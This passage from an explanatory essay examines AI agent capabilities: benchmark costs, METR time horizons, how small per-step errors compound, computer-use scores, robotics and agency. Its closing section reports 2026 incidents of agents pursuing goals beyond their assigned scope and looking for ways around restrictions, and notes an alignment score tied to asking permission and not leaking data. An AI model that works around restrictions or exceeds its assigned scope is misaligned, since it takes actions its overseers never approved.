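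Models' thinking also costs much more than people's. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it. The gap has been shrinking quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect run cost $4,100, or about $75 a game, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% for $1,500, or about $27 a game.

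An agent has to remember what it learned for the length of one game, but its score doesn't depend on whether it could play the same game a month later. The mutant mice in the labyrinth experiment remembered their route for weeks. To play the game again later, a model with fixed weights would have to keep its notes or rediscover the rules.

### How long an agent can keep going

Finishing a long job requires persistence as well as quick learning. METR measures this with time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Its procedure has four steps:

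1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each takes them.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task for a person.
4. The length at which the curve falls to 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

One can write such a curve as

p = 1 / [1 + (t / H)ᵇ]

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success declines. If H is 16 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour one. The hours refer to human work. The model itself may finish in much less time.

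In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The horizon is estimated by fitting a curve to both successes and failures, and a very capable model fails few of the tasks. If only five tasks were longer than 16 hours, one extra success would raise the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points, which could move the estimated horizon by many hours. The figure is evidence that Mythos Preview can do some tasks that take a person two working days, but it is not a good basis for comparing the strongest models.

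A long horizon also isn't evidence of learning. An expert may need 16 hours for a programming task because there is a lot of code to write, not because it requires any new idea. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a game that takes people tens of hours, yet the same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. The internet has many guides to *Pokémon*, so a model can persist at the game without discovering much.

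### Why small errors matter

Small failure rates add up over a long task, as they did for BioAgent's laboratory robot. If each of n steps succeeds with probability q, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task, the chance of finishing is qⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

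An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Raising the per-step rate to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the agent's time horizon about ten times longer, but it raises the score on an ordinary test of single steps by less than one percentage point. This may partly explain why time horizons have grown so quickly.

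Agents can also get further by repairing their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. Its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes. BioAgent's retries had a similar but smaller effect.

Some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong customer. Others are hard to notice because they come from a misunderstanding. An agent with the wrong idea of its goal may carry out every step perfectly, so checking each step against its plan won't reveal the problem. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a single false belief may make a thousand steps useless. ARC Prize observed that models tend to play well once they understand a game, which suggests that, for the strongest models, failing to understand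 is now often a bigger obstacle than careless moves.

### Ordinary computers and real businesses

Ordinary computer work has fewer definite rules than a puzzle game. Programs open unexpected windows, websites change and instructions are incomplete. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents operate a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations of how quickly the models respond.

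An agent that fails more than a quarter of such tasks still needs supervision. With an independent 72.6% chance of success at each task, it would complete ten out of ten about 4% of the time. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was also modest compared with the one on ARC-AGI-3, where the standard score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the same two models. Another test of computer use showed a similarly small gain. Mowshowitz reports that the company Browser Use measured 82% for GPT-6.2 Sol at operating a web browser, compared with 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol, although the newer model was faster and 35% cheaper.

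These slower gains fit Patel's argument that agents improve less on tasks that developers can't easily have them repeat thousands of times. But a test that starts at 65.7% has less room for improvement than one that starts at 7.8%, so the percentages alone don't show that his explanation is right.

Users report a different weakness. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The company Every tried it on its staff's own work and found that it stopped too soon when building complete programs. Other users were pleased, including one who said it had finished a mathematics project that had occupied him and another model for two months. These users chose to comment, so their impressions don't show how common either experience is.

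Still, these complaints contrast sharply with the same model's perfect score at inferring the goals of games. In a game, a level ends when the player has done the right thing, but a person who asks for a report may not know exactly what they want until they read a draft, and the agent gets no signal that it has misunderstood. Inferring a goal from the rules of a closed world may therefore be quite a different skill from working out what somebody means.

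Trials of whole businesses would test these abilities together, over longer periods. Paktechstan, the site that published Faisal's article, reported in December that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours and that all of them lost money. Many businesses run by people also lose money in their first three days, so the result means little without a comparison to human managers. The trial gives no evidence that an agent can already run a company, and it was too short to show whether the agents were learning from their losses.

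### Robots

Housework, one of The Transmitter's examples of what AI could not do, also requires physical skill on top of all these demands. The newest result is encouraging but very limited. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous high was 20%, and was also faster. He concludes that robotics is "quickly falling to the bitter lesson", Sutton's argument for relying on general methods and computing power.

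A doubled score is good evidence of rapid progress. But 41% is far below the reliability a household would need, and one test score doesn't measure how much help or practice a robot needs in a new kitchen.

In the BioAgent study, a laboratory robot needed about nine accepted demonstrations for each skill in its first protocol. Thirsty mice learned a route through a labyrinth after about ten drinks. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the mice practised without help, whereas people showed the robot many of its movements.

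Astra's efficiency in games may not carry over to robots. In a game, it can list the possible actions and see the whole grid. A robot wiping a table has to control many joints at once, cannot see under its own hand, and may get a slightly different result each time it makes the same movement.

### Persistence and agency

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents kept pursuing a goal beyond the scope their developers had assigned. These incidents raise the question of whether the agents have agency as defined at the start, which requires adapting goals as well as pursuing them.

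Current agents meet part of that definition. An agent that finds its way blocked, works out another route and keeps track of its plan shows several of the capacities that Chai and Railton list, even if it did not choose its final goal.

The evidence that current agents can adapt their goals is weaker. An agent that looks for a way around a restriction has changed its method but kept its goal. A mouse heading for water, by contrast, gives up the trip when an owl appears, because safety now matters more than thirst. An employee who discovers that a task would require breaking into another company's computers should also stop, and doing so would not show a lack of agency. An agent that persists in such a situation may be pursuing one objective too strongly and giving too little weight to the others.

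Asking before acting is one measurable sign that an agent considers more than the task. Although GPT-6.2 Astra can finish every game in ARC-AGI-3, it scored only 37.6% on alignment in results that Mowshowitz quotes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. That was still about four times the previous best of 9.3%, and much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which it asked for permission first and didn't leak personal data.
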